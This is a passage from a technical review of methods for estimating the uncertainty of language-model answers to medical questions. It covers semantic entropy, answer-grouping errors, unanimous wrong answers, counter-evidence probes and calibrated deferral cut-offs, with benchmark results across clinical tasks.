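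An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Comparing vectors takes less computation than testing every pair of answers for entailment. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps the entropy formula and replaces only the grouping step. It attaches the question to each answer, converts the result into a vector and groups answers whose vectors are close together. Other methods skip the groups and use the average similarity between vectors as the score. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) ran a diagnostic agent five times on each of 551 hospital cases and found that the consistency of its diagnoses predicted errors better than any other signal they tried.

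However, Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that embeddings may rate two statements as very similar because they concern the same subject, even if they contradict each other. "Start warfarin" and "stop warfarin" are an obvious medical example. The risk is probably smaller when the answers are names of different diseases, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, than when they are instructions.

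Alternatively, a second language model can read all the samples together, pick out the most common answer and count how many samples match it, which measures agreement directly. This model can use medical knowledge that a general entailment program may lack, such as the fact that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug. If it also sorts the remaining answers into groups, the software can compute entropy. *Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) used GPT-5-mini this way on medical licensing questions with the answer options removed.

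Word-Sequence Entropy, which Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Word-Sequence Entropy*, designed for medical questions, doesn't sort answers into groups at all. It starts from the token probabilities and gives more weight to the words that carry the meaning. To find them, the software removes each word in turn and measures how similar the shortened answer is to the original. A word's relevance is 1 minus that similarity. For example, in a sentence that names mother-to-child transmission as the main way children catch HIV, removing "the" changes almost nothing, while removing "mother-to-child" changes the claim. The uncertainty of an answer is then

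U = Σ −log p(tᵢ) × R(tᵢ)

where R(tᵢ) is the relevance of the word that contains token i. Hesitation over "the" hardly counts, and hesitation over the route of transmission counts heavily. A further step lowers the uncertainty of answers that resemble the other samples, and the final score is the average over all samples.

The researchers tested seven small models on five medical datasets, with five samples per question. The mean AUROC was 0.62 for Word-Sequence Entropy and 0.59 for semantic entropy. Both are much lower than the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported, and on MedMCQA semantic entropy scored 0.51, barely better than chance. The grading may partly explain the low scores. The researchers counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer exceeded 0.5, so an answer worded like the reference could pass even if it named the wrong drug. The results show a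 modest advantage for Word-Sequence Entropy over semantic entropy in small models, but provide little evidence of how well either method detects clinically important errors.

All these methods ask the same question repeatedly. Another approach is to change the wording of the question, which Farquhar and colleagues suggest as an extension of their own method. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the idea to multiple-choice questions, including MedQA and MedMCQA. A language model rewrites each question without changing its meaning, and the software averages the probability of each option over the different versions:

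p̄(y) = (1/B) Σ p(y | version b), summed over the B versions

If the model gives option A a probability of 0.9 for one wording and 0.3 for another, the average of 0.6 shows an uncertainty that neither wording shows alone.

Changing the question can expose errors that repeating it cannot. Testoni and Calixto describe a patient with kidney failure caused by cirrhosis, which GPT-5.1 identified correctly. When they added a sentence saying that the patient was homosexual, the model instead diagnosed kidney disease caused by HIV, although the case gave no evidence for it. Semantic entropy stayed low, so repeated runs on the altered case would mostly agree on the wrong answer. Comparing them with runs on the original case would reveal the problem.

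Paraphrasing a question can change its meaning. If "breathless when lying flat" becomes "breathless", the question loses a clue to heart failure, and the answers may differ because of that change. Paraphrasing also doesn't expose every error, because some models choose the same wrong option however the question is phrased.

### When the grouping goes wrong

Semantic entropy depends on software to judge which answers mean the same thing. Penny-Dimri and colleagues had three specialists check this step on 105 of the examination questions. The grouping was fully successful on only 30% of them. A question passed only if every group had a distinct meaning that all its answers shared, so one misplaced answer out of ten was enough to fail it. The entropy score was still informative about which answers were wrong.

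This is possible because if the software splits groups too readily on easy and difficult questions alike, all the scores rise together and their order may hardly change. A fixed cut-off is more sensitive to this error. The anaphylaxis answers show how much one mistake can change a score.

| How the software groups the five answers | Group sizes | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 |
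| It treats 500 micrograms and 0.5 mg as different doses | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| It groups by drug and ignores the route | 4, 1 | 0.50 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, the system would flag the question if it grouped the answers correctly, but not if it ignored the route. With a cut-off of 1.2, it would flag the question only if it failed to convert the units.

Equivalent answers are often wrongly split when they express numbers or units differently. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification* found that standard entailment models often fail to match "20" with "twenty". *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) describes a system that checked statements against clinical trial reports. Of 224 statements with reworded numbers, the system misjudged 34 whose original wording it had judged correctly. The errors included conversions from milligrams to micrograms and from nine months to 39 weeks. Newer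 models probably convert units more reliably, but entailment checkers are often small, older models because the software has to run them many times.

Differences in detail also cause wrong splits. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about a television service's launch date. Some samples gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year, so the software put them in separate groups and marked a correct answer as unreliable. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), several samples correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia but added invented facts about the city. The short answers did not entail these additions, so the entropy was close to its maximum even though nearly all the samples agreed on the capital. The remedy was to extract a short answer from each sample before comparing them.

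Wrong splits waste clinicians' time on checking answers that were fine. Wrong merges are more dangerous because they hide disagreement. Suppose all five samples had recommended intramuscular adrenaline, three at 0.5 mg and two at 5 mg, which is ten times the correct dose. The entropy should be 0.67. If the software ignored the dose, the entropy would be 0, the same as for a unanimous answer, even though the disagreement between samples had revealed the error.

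Entailment models make mistakes of this kind. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification* reports that they often match dates only a day apart. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2026) describes a model that read a trial report with a 21-day treatment cycle and accepted that the cycle lasted 28, 30 or 31 days, which are all lengths of a month. It rejected the other values tested between 26 and 34. The error appeared only when the prompt included two worked examples, so a small change to the prompt can create or remove it.

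Embeddings may be worse at this. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether they preserve differences between numbers in financial text, and found accuracy only slightly better than chance on average. They should be tested on prescriptions before anyone relies on them to distinguish 0.5 mg from 5 mg. Word-Sequence Entropy may also give the dose too little weight, if the scores from its similarity models hardly change when a number is removed from a sentence.

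Outside medicine, *Anchor and Check* (2026) tested the effect of imperfect grouping on two sets of short factual questions. When the researchers replaced exact text matching with a small entailment model, AUROC fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method based on agreement. They also examined 200 pairs of answers that the model had merged and found that 8% clearly should not have been. For answers of a few words, comparing tidied-up text may therefore work better than using a weak model to compare meanings.

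The order of the samples can also change the result. The shortcut of comparing each answer with only the first member of each group assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. That assumption fails when one answer is vague. For short claims, Farquhar and colleagues use a looser test that matches two answers if one entails the other and neither contradicts it. Suppose three samples say "adrenaline", "intramuscular adrenaline" and "intravenous adrenaline". If the vague answer comes first, both others match it and the entropy is 0. If the intramuscular answer comes first, the intravenous one contradicts it and starts a new group, so the entropy is 0.64. Li and Du avoid this problem by letting an answer belong partly to several groups, with weights that combine entailment and embedding similarity.

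Some of these errors are easy to prevent. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification* converts number words into digits and dates into a standard format before grouping, and a medical system could do the same with units and drug names. But no general rule can determine which differences matter. Testoni and Calixto, who state that no single grouping is uniquely correct, instructed their model to group answers that name the same drug or class of drugs. That works for questions about which treatment to choose, but for a dosing question it would group a safe dose with a fatal one. Extracting a short answer carries the same risk, because reducing each sample to "adrenaline" removes the dose and route before the comparison.

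## The case against trusting agreement

Even software that groups answers perfectly cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. Suppose a new guideline halves the recommended dose of a drug a year after a model's training ended. The training data contains the old dose on hundreds of pages and the new one on none, so ten samples will probably all give the old dose. Agreement is then 1 and entropy is 0, as they would be for a drug whose dose never changed. Drawing a hundred samples would only provide stronger evidence that the model consistently gives the old dose.

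### Why repetition cannot expose a learned mistake

Sceptics argue that agreement measures how much probability a model assigns to an answer, and that a wrong answer can receive as much as a right one. The standard version of semantic entropy cannot distinguish these cases either. When all the samples fall into one group, that group's share is 1 and the entropy is 0, whatever the token probabilities are.

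A more accurate model may even make disagreement less useful. The invented figures below show how two models might perform on the same 100 questions.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all samples agree | 60 | 80 |
| Correct, samples differ | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong, samples differ | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong, all samples agree | 10 | 8 |

The stronger model's unanimous answers are wrong less often than the weaker model's, at 8 of 88 (9%) compared with 10 of 70 (14%). But disagreement could reveal only a fifth of the stronger model's errors, compared with half of the weaker model's.

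Tan and colleagues found a similar trend in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On science questions, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models. Errors that were the same in every sample were about as common or slightly more common. The researchers then used four models and two question sets to test whether several methods could tell each kind of error from correct answers.

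| Method | AUROC for errors that vary | AUROC for errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The first row is almost true by definition, because the researchers identified the repeated errors by checking that all the samples agreed. Correct answers vary a little more, which is why semantic entropy often scores below 0.5. The last row is more informative. The classifier examines the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer, which differ somewhat between right and wrong answers even when the answers are stable. A hospital would need past errors to train such a classifier, as well as access to the model's internals.

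Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy detects only arbitrary errors, but argue that these were a large part of the problem. Semantic entropy outperformed their trained classifier, even though the classifier could in principle recognise other kinds of error. Their inference was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it weakens if arbitrary errors are the ones that disappear as models improve.

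A model can repeat an error even when it has the relevant fact. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined questions for which the models had the correct knowledge and found that many of their wrong answers still had high probability and low semantic entropy. The pneumonia question described earlier may be an example, since the explanations were sound except that they overlooked the week in hospital. A reminder might correct an oversight like that, but a model that has never seen a drug's new dose needs new information.

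### How often unanimous medical answers are wrong

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang and colleagues measured the problem in a medical question-answering system that works in rounds. The system takes eight samples from Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, at a temperature of 0.7. It stops if they all agree. Otherwise, it searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and asks again, for up to eight rounds. The table covers the questions on which all eight samples agreed in the first round.

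| Benchmark | Questions with a unanimous first vote | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical questions only) | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert-level questions) | 29% | 79.0% |

The MedQA rate corresponds to the 100 wrong answers out of 746 mentioned earlier. On MedXpertQA the model had stable preferences for wrong options. Its overall accuracy was close to guessing, but eight random choices would almost never match. An agreement of 1 therefore has no fixed error rate. The rate was about one in seven on MedQA and four in five on MedXpertQA, and a clinician who saw only the vote could not tell which applied.

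The rate also depends on the model. For HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model of the same size trained for medical reasoning, 6.2% of unanimous MedQA answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues did not test any large model.

Some of these "errors" may be faults in the examinations. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) had clinicians check MedQA for missing information, ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, and also reported accuracy without the questions they rejected. In *Medmarks* (2026), a physician reviewed samples from four medical benchmarks and found many questions that nobody could answer as written. For example, a MedMCQA question about the right blade angle for a dental procedure has only the letters A, B, C and D as its options.

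Faulty questions probably explain only part of Qwen's 100 unanimous errors on MedQA. OpenAI's o1-preview missed about 51 MedQA questions. Even if the answer key was wrong on all 51, and all 51 were among Qwen's unanimous errors, about half of the 100 would still be genuine errors. This assumes that o1-preview did not match faulty keys by luck or because they were in its training data.

Disagreement is still a useful warning sign. On MedQA, the error rate was 13.4% when the samples agreed at once and 58.2% when they took four rounds to agree, so a split first vote is a good reason for caution. The objection is to treating unanimity as proof. Eryılmaz and colleagues, whose own results favour flagging, recommend using disagreement to sort questions, but "never as a certificate of correctness".

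### Stable answers on trick questions and heart tracings

Familiar patterns can also lead a model to the same wrong answer repeatedly. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions in which a common medical association points to the wrong option. In one, a patient takes an anticoagulant, which often suggests a bleed in the brain, but has no brain. GPT-4o still reasoned that an abnormal brain-wave recording might indicate a bleed. In another, OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

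The best four models scored between 48% and 52%, while five physicians averaged 66%. The researchers ran each model 15 times per question and treated agreement among the answers as its confidence. Even the best models were overconfident by this measure, with more agreement than their accuracy justified. Smaller models were generally worse.

Some of the overconfidence may come from the settings that Kim and colleagues used. They set the temperature to 0 where they could, and varied the runs by changing the patient's age by up to ten days. Samples at a temperature of 0.7 or 1 would probably have differed more, and the method relies on that variation.

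Kim and colleagues also examined the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed. DeepSeek-R1, the best model, answered 45% of these questions correctly in at least 11 of 15 runs and another 40% correctly in at most four. The researchers call the second group "confidently incorrect", but a model can be wrong 11 times without choosing the same wrong option each time, so some of these errors may not be reproducible. They also acknowledge that clinicians are unlikely to meet such cases in practice. The study is better evidence that familiar cues can produce overconfidence than of how often this happens in ordinary care. Its models also date from late 2024 and early 2025.

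Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, report what looks like a more direct conflict between consistency and accuracy. They showed 13 electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to five commercial models, five times each. Each model chose from fixed options for six features, such as whether the rhythm was regular. The researchers measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa:

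κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if the runs always match and 0 if they match no more often than chance would produce.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.3% | 0.727 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64.4% | 0.605 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6% | 0.513 |
| Grok 4.1 | 58.2% | 0.198 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 64.9% | 0.030 |

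Of the five models, the most consistent had the lowest accuracy and the least consistent had the highest. All five scored below 75.6%, the accuracy that would have resulted from ignoring the recordings and always giving the most common label for each feature.

With only 13 recordings, the differences in accuracy could easily be chance. Stelling and colleagues estimate that an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 24 percentage points either way. They also point to an earlier comparison on 40 recordings, in which DeepSeek R1 was more consistent than GPT-4o (kappa 0.71 against 0.47) but less accurate, typically getting 22 right to GPT-4o's 27.

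Kappa may also understate how consistent some models were. Suppose a model reads 13 recordings five times each, calling the rhythm "irregular" once for each of three recordings and "regular" in the other 62 readings. Two readings of the same recording then match 91% of the time, but kappa is −0.05, because a model that nearly always gives one label would match itself that often by chance. Stelling and colleagues note that this effect may explain some of their low kappa values, especially for rhythm.

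The study's table compares models with one another, while a system that flags doubtful answers compares questions put to the same model. Claude's unanimous readings might still have been more accurate than its divided ones, but the study does not test this. Its results are a good reason not to choose a model for its consistency, but they do not show whether disagreement can identify that model's weaker answers.

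Stelling and colleagues also see an advantage in consistent errors because people can find and correct them. A hospital that tests a model on past cases with known answers will see a reproducible error on the first run, while an arbitrary one may not appear until a patient's case triggers it. Such testing only catches errors that the model makes on those past cases.

### Comparing the reasons behind identical answers

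Wang and colleagues respond to the objection with ProbeGuard, a method that examines more than the answers when a vote is unanimous. The first of its two checks compares the explanations. If eight samples give the same answer because the model knows the relevant mechanism, the researchers expect all eight explanations to cite it. If the answer comes from a misconception, they expect the model to make up a different justification each time.

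From each explanation, a program extracts up to three concluding sentences, which it finds by looking for words such as "therefore" and "most likely". Full explanations would be too long for the entailment model, and they share so much vocabulary that they would look alike even when their logic differed. The entailment model then estimates the probability that each conclusion entails each of the others, and the score is

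RSE = average of min(eᵢⱼ, eⱼᵢ) over all pairs

Here eᵢⱼ is the probability that conclusion i entails conclusion j. If one conclusion entails another with probability 0.9 and the reverse probability is 0.2, the pair contributes 0.2. Eight samples make 28 pairs. RSE stands for rationale semantic entropy, but the name is misleading because a higher value means that explanations support one another better.

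The score was only slightly informative among unanimous answers, with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on the medical part of MMLU-Pro. One reason may be that a shared misconception can produce the same reasoning as well as the same answer. In the pneumonia question, all eight explanations rested on the same unstated assumption, so they were wrong in the same way.

### Looking for evidence against the answer

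The second check, which the researchers call a counter-evidence probe, challenges the answer directly:

1. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence against the unanimous answer.
2. The system searches its medical library and retrieves up to eight documents.
3. The model answers the question eight more times with these documents in the prompt. The instructions ask it to re-examine the answer but not to change it unless the evidence warrants it.
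4. The software computes the keep rate, the share of the new samples that still give the original answer.

For the pneumonia question, one search query was for common causes of hospital-acquired pneumonia in stroke patients. With the retrieved documents in the prompt, all eight new samples gave the correct answer and none kept the original wrong one, so the keep rate was 0. On a question about the antibody IgA, the original answer was right, and all eight new samples kept it despite the search for contrary evidence.

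Most cases were less clear-cut. The researchers counted an answer as flipped if it no longer won the vote among the new samples. Across MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU-Pro, 14.0–26.5% of wrong unanimous answers flipped, compared with 3.3–5.5% of correct ones. To find out what caused the flips, the researchers repeated the test on MedQA with parts of the prompt removed or replaced.

| What the model received | Wrong answers that flipped | Correct answers that flipped |
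|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence and an instruction to re-examine | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| The instruction without documents | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The instruction with irrelevant documents | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Counter-evidence with a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The documents caused nearly all the flips, so the probe brings in information that the samples did not use, as well as testing whether the model gives way under pressure. This is why it can expose errors that further repetition cannot. In the outdated-dose example, it could reveal the error if the library contained the new guideline and the search found it.

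Flip rates make the probe look more powerful than it is, because correct unanimous answers greatly outnumber wrong ones. On MedQA, 14 of the 100 wrong answers flipped (14.0%), as did about 27 of the 646 correct ones (4.2%). A flipped answer was therefore wrong about one time in three, often enough to justify a check by a clinician. But 86 wrong answers did not flip, so 12.2% of the answers that passed were still wrong, only slightly less than the 13.4% before the probe.

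The system should not simply adopt the new answer, because by the same numbers that would correct at most 14 answers and make about 27 correct answers wrong. The keep rate is more informative than flips alone, because an answer that drops from eight votes to five is suspect even though it has not flipped. The keep rate's AUROC among unanimous answers ranged from 0.638 to 0.729 on the three benchmarks.

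Some models change their answers much more readily. Llama-3.1-8B flipped on up to 28.3% of its correct unanimous answers and 54.2% of its wrong ones. *Who Flips?* (2026) studies this weakness by having a model write a coherent argument for a wrong option. In a new session, the same model or another one answers the question and, if it is right, receives that argument. The researchers have published a collection of the arguments most effective at making models abandon correct answers. A search for counter-evidence could retrieve misleading text that is just as persuasive, so a hospital would have to measure how often its own model abandons correct answers before treating a flip as a warning.

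### Setting a cut-off that limits errors

ProbeGuard puts the keep rate and the explanation score on a common scale and adds them. The system answers if the total is above a cut-off and otherwise defers. Choosing the cut-off by its error rate on past questions with known answers is unreliable, because a cut-off can do well on those questions by luck. When Wang and colleagues tried a simple version of this method on all MedQA questions with a target error rate of 10%, the error rate on new questions was 15.7%.

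They instead use a procedure called Learn-then-Test, which accepts a cut-off only if luck is an unlikely explanation for its low error rate. They first separate the questions on which the samples agreed at once from those on which they agreed later. Questions that never reach agreement go to a clinician. For each of the other two groups, the procedure has four steps:

1. It tries 20 cut-offs, which would let the system answer 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the past questions in the group.
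2. For each cut-off, it counts the questions above it, n, and the errors among them, E.
3. It computes the probability of seeing E or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit, α.
4. It chooses the cut-off with the highest coverage for which this probability is low enough.

The probability in the third step comes from the binomial distribution:

p = P[Bin(n, α) ≤ E]

Testing 20 cut-offs in each of two groups gives 40 chances to be misled. To keep the total risk below 5%, the procedure requires p to be at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125. If 100 past questions lie above a cut-off and the limit is 15%, four errors give p = 0.0004, which passes, but five give p = 0.0016, which fails. The observed error rate therefore has to be far below the limit when data are scarce. With 400 questions, a rate of nearly 10% would pass.

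Over 50 random splits of the unanimous MedQA questions, with half for calibration and half for testing, the method answered an average of 55.3% of the test questions at the 15% error limit. The error rate among the answered questions averaged 9.0% and stayed below 15% in every split. Since only 59% of MedQA questions had unanimous answers, the answered questions were about 32% of the whole examination.

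A 15% limit is generous because the unanimous answers already had an error rate of 13.4%, so a system that answered all of them would have met the limit without any check. The checks reduced the error rate by a third, but the system deferred 45% of the questions. With more MedQA questions for calibration, coverage rose to 89.2% at the 15% limit. A stricter limit of 10% also became possible, but the system could then answer only 21.9% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 6.5%.

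The guarantee holds even with a poor score, though coverage will be lower, but it requires past and future questions in each group to be independent draws from the same population. A hospital therefore could not rely on a cut-off calibrated on examination questions, and would need to recalibrate if its patients changed or a new disease appeared. Even two examinations can be too different to combine. When the researchers pooled the calibration questions from MedQA and MMLU-Pro, no cut-off passed at any limit they tried.

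The 15% limit also applies to the group as a whole, not to each kind of patient within it. In emergency medicine, 26.2% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and 19.1% of those the system chose to answer were still wrong, which is above the limit. In endocrinology, 4.0% of those the system chose to answer were wrong. These rates are rough because emergency medicine had only 42 unanimous questions and endocrinology had 51, but an emergency department could not assume that a hospital-wide limit protected its own patients. Wang and colleagues suggest calibrating each specialty separately once it has enough cases.

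### How much the checks add

Wang and colleagues also built a score for all questions, unanimous or not. It combines 34 features of the system's records, such as how quickly the samples agreed, how long a minority answer persisted and how well the explanations matched. Its AUROC on MedQA was 0.696, which they compare with 0.512 for agreement in the final round. That comparison overstates their method's advantage because the system stops as soon as its samples agree, so final agreement is 1 for every question that reaches consensus. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* notes that this design accounts for part of the near-chance result.

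The entropy of the first eight answers is a fairer comparison, and it does almost as well.

| Benchmark | Entropy of the first eight answers | ProbeGuard's score for all questions |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.681 | 0.696 |
| MMLU-Pro (medical questions only) | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| MedMCQA | 0.641 | 0.659 |

A hospital that already samples eight answers would gain little from the extra features on questions like these. The difference was larger with Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA (0.790 against 0.825), while entropy was slightly better with HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on MMLU-Pro.

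Counting votes cannot separate correct unanimous answers from wrong ones, but the keep rate and explanation score together did so with an AUROC of 0.685 on MedQA. This is still a modest signal, since the wrong answer would look safer in nearly a third of comparisons between a wrong unanimous answer and a correct one.

The probe also adds a lot of computation. The system took a median of 72 seconds to answer a unanimous MedQA question, and the probe added 114 seconds and 4,381 generated tokens. Wang and colleagues found that the average log-probability of the generated text, which requires no further answers, had an AUROC of 0.680 among the unanimous answers, almost the same as the two checks together. Combining all three raised the AUROC to 0.730. On the full set of MedQA questions, log-probability did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.400, so it was useful only after the vote had separated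 the unanimous answers from the rest.

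## How well disagreement predicts error in clinical tests

Published AUROCs for disagreement on medical questions range from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.97 (nearly perfect). This range comes partly from differences in the models and clinical tasks, and partly from how researchers collected the answers and decided which were correct.

### A pre-registered test on four tasks

Eryılmaz and colleagues preregistered their study of downloadable models, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. For each question, they took ten answers to a plain prompt and computed the entropy of those answers. Their results, from August 2026, cover four tasks. BioASQ and PubMedQA are benchmarks of biomedical research questions, and LongHealth contains questions about long patient records. In the emergency department task, the model uses a patient's record to predict the disposition,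 such as admission or discharge.

| Task | AUROC (95% confidence interval) | Gain in accuracy from answering only the more confident half |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | 0.58 (0.56–0.60) | 4.9 points |
| Emergency department disposition | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 4.3 points |

On every task, withholding the least confident half of the answers worked better than withholding half at random. It also improved accuracy more than any of the 12 prompting techniques the researchers tried, some of which made the model check its own work in several passes. Of 176 comparisons with a baseline prompt, 52 were significantly better and 54 significantly worse, and the best technique added 2.9 points. The comparison is biased towards withholding, though, because a system with a better prompt still answers every question. In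 the emergency department, withholding would leave half the patients without an answer from the system, for a gain of 4.3 points.

The confidence intervals may be too narrow. The PubMedQA result is based on 1,990 cases, but that benchmark has only 500 test questions, so the count probably includes several models' answers to the same question. Because models often fail on the same questions, these answers provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions would.

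Disagreement predicted error better on some tasks because the wrong answers there varied more. On LongHealth, average agreement was 0.94 for correct answers and 0.77 for wrong ones. In the emergency department task, the averages were 0.83 and 0.79, so vote counts were of little use for distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

One likely reason disagreement predicts disposition errors poorly is that disposition depends partly on facts outside the record, such as whether anyone at home can look after the patient. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and the hospital admitted 80 of them. The best prediction is admission for all 100, which is right for 80 and wrong for 20. Because the records are identical, the sampled answers would vary as much for the 80 as for the 20. Disagreement would therefore detect errors among these patients with an AUROC of about 0.5, even if the model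 were excellent.

The number of possible answers may matter too. If a task has only two outcomes, agreement can't fall below 50% even when the model is guessing, whereas ten guesses at a free-text question can produce ten different answers. On the free-text task, grouping answers with an entailment model gave an AUROC of 0.692, little better than the 0.686 from simple matching rules.

### Ultrasound cases and the combined score

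Han and colleagues tested newer commercial models on images. They took 94 ultrasound cases from 330 quizzes on the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine website, keeping only those with answer options. They sampled each model 20 times per case at a temperature of 1, and each response included a confidence percentage. The table gives the accuracy of the vote and the AUROC of three scores.

| Model | Accuracy of the vote | Agreement | Average stated confidence | Combined score |
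|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.790 | 0.661 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.740 | 0.659 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0.668 | 0.636 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.577 | 0.592 | 0.629 |

Agreement was most informative for the most accurate model, Gemini, and least informative for the least accurate. This is only weak evidence against the worry that disagreement becomes less useful as models improve, because even Gemini was wrong on 26 of the 94 cases. The pattern might not hold for a model that makes few errors.

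GPT-4o scored low despite answering consistently. Its runs agreed with one another about as well as Gemini's (Fleiss' kappa of 0.77–0.79 against 0.79–0.80), but its leading answer was wrong in more than half the cases, and it repeated wrong answers almost as consistently as correct ones.

Disagreement has worked better for GPT-4o on other material. Wienholt and colleagues found that entropy identified many of its wrong answers to radiology questions. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports an AUROC of 0.87 on licensing examinations even for GPT-4o's token probabilities, a different signal. The ultrasound result is also imprecise because it rests on 94 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of GPT-4o's agreement runs from 0.46 to 0.69, so the signal could be useless or moderately useful.

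The last column of the table combines votes with stated confidence. For each answer option a, the score is

S(a) = (number of samples that chose a / n) × average confidence stated in those samples

and the system returns the option with the highest score. In the researchers' example, 12 of 20 samples choose A with an average confidence of 80%, and eight choose B with 90%. A scores 48 and B scores 36, so the system returns A with a confidence of 48%.

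Combining agreement with stated confidence can separate unanimous answers, which agreement alone cannot. If all 20 samples agree, the combined score equals their average stated confidence, so a unanimous answer with 95% confidence ranks above one with 70%. The score can therefore detect some errors that the model repeats in every sample, provided that the model states lower confidence when it makes them.

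It also improves calibration, as lower expected calibration errors show.

| Model | Agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.168 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 0.206 | 0.098 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.304 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 0.413 | 0.356 |

Part of this improvement comes from the fact that multiplying agreement by a percentage can only lower it, and agreement overstated accuracy for all four models. Rescaling agreement using past cases could correct the same excess without asking the models for their confidence. For GPT-4o, the combined score still missed the true accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points.

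Han and colleagues devised the combined score after collecting these data and warn that it may fit the 94 cases better than new ones. Its advantage in ranking is small compared with the uncertainty. Gemini's AUROC was 0.826 (0.731–0.920) with the combined score and 0.790 (0.682–0.897) with agreement alone. Claude's AUROC was nearly the same with the combined score (0.676) as with the entropy-based score (0.671).

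The quiz cases are also public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Memorised answers would be correct and unanimous, making agreement look more reliable than it is. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between older cases and those published from February 2025 onwards, but the later group had only 22 cases.

### Differences between specialties

A hospital also needs to know whether a result from one specialty holds in another. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten downloadable models on 1,810 examination questions: 870 from six common specialties (145 each) and 940 from five fields that medical benchmarks rarely cover, such as occupational therapy. The models answered each question ten times, and software grouped the answers by the option chosen.

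They also tested three OpenAI models. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy for six of the 11 fields.

| Field | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Cardiology | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Paediatrics | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gastroenterology | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Speech-language pathology | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

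Many of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 was wrong on only about 15 of the 145 cardiology questions and six or seven of the 106 in clinical psychology, so a few answers could change the AUROC substantially. The two smaller models did not match its high AUROC in cardiology. Results were more consistent in paediatrics, where all three models had an AUROC of at least 0.81.

The result for speech-language pathology may reflect the questions more than the models. All 13 models in the study scored between 27% and 35% in that field, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although GPT-4.1 scored at least 87% in every other field. Testoni and Calixto note that the dataset's creators saw the same pattern. A faulty answer key would explain the low scores. It would also mean that the grades had little to do with whether answers were correct, so no uncertainty score could predict them.

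The calibration figures for the OpenAI models are hard to interpret. In speech-language pathology, the average of GPT-4.1's expected calibration error and Brier score was 0.016, which is almost perfect. But if 31% of answers are correct and the confidence scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, the ordinary Brier score is at least 0.21. The paper may have measured correctness differently for calibration, so these figures do not show that GPT-4.1's percentages are trustworthy.

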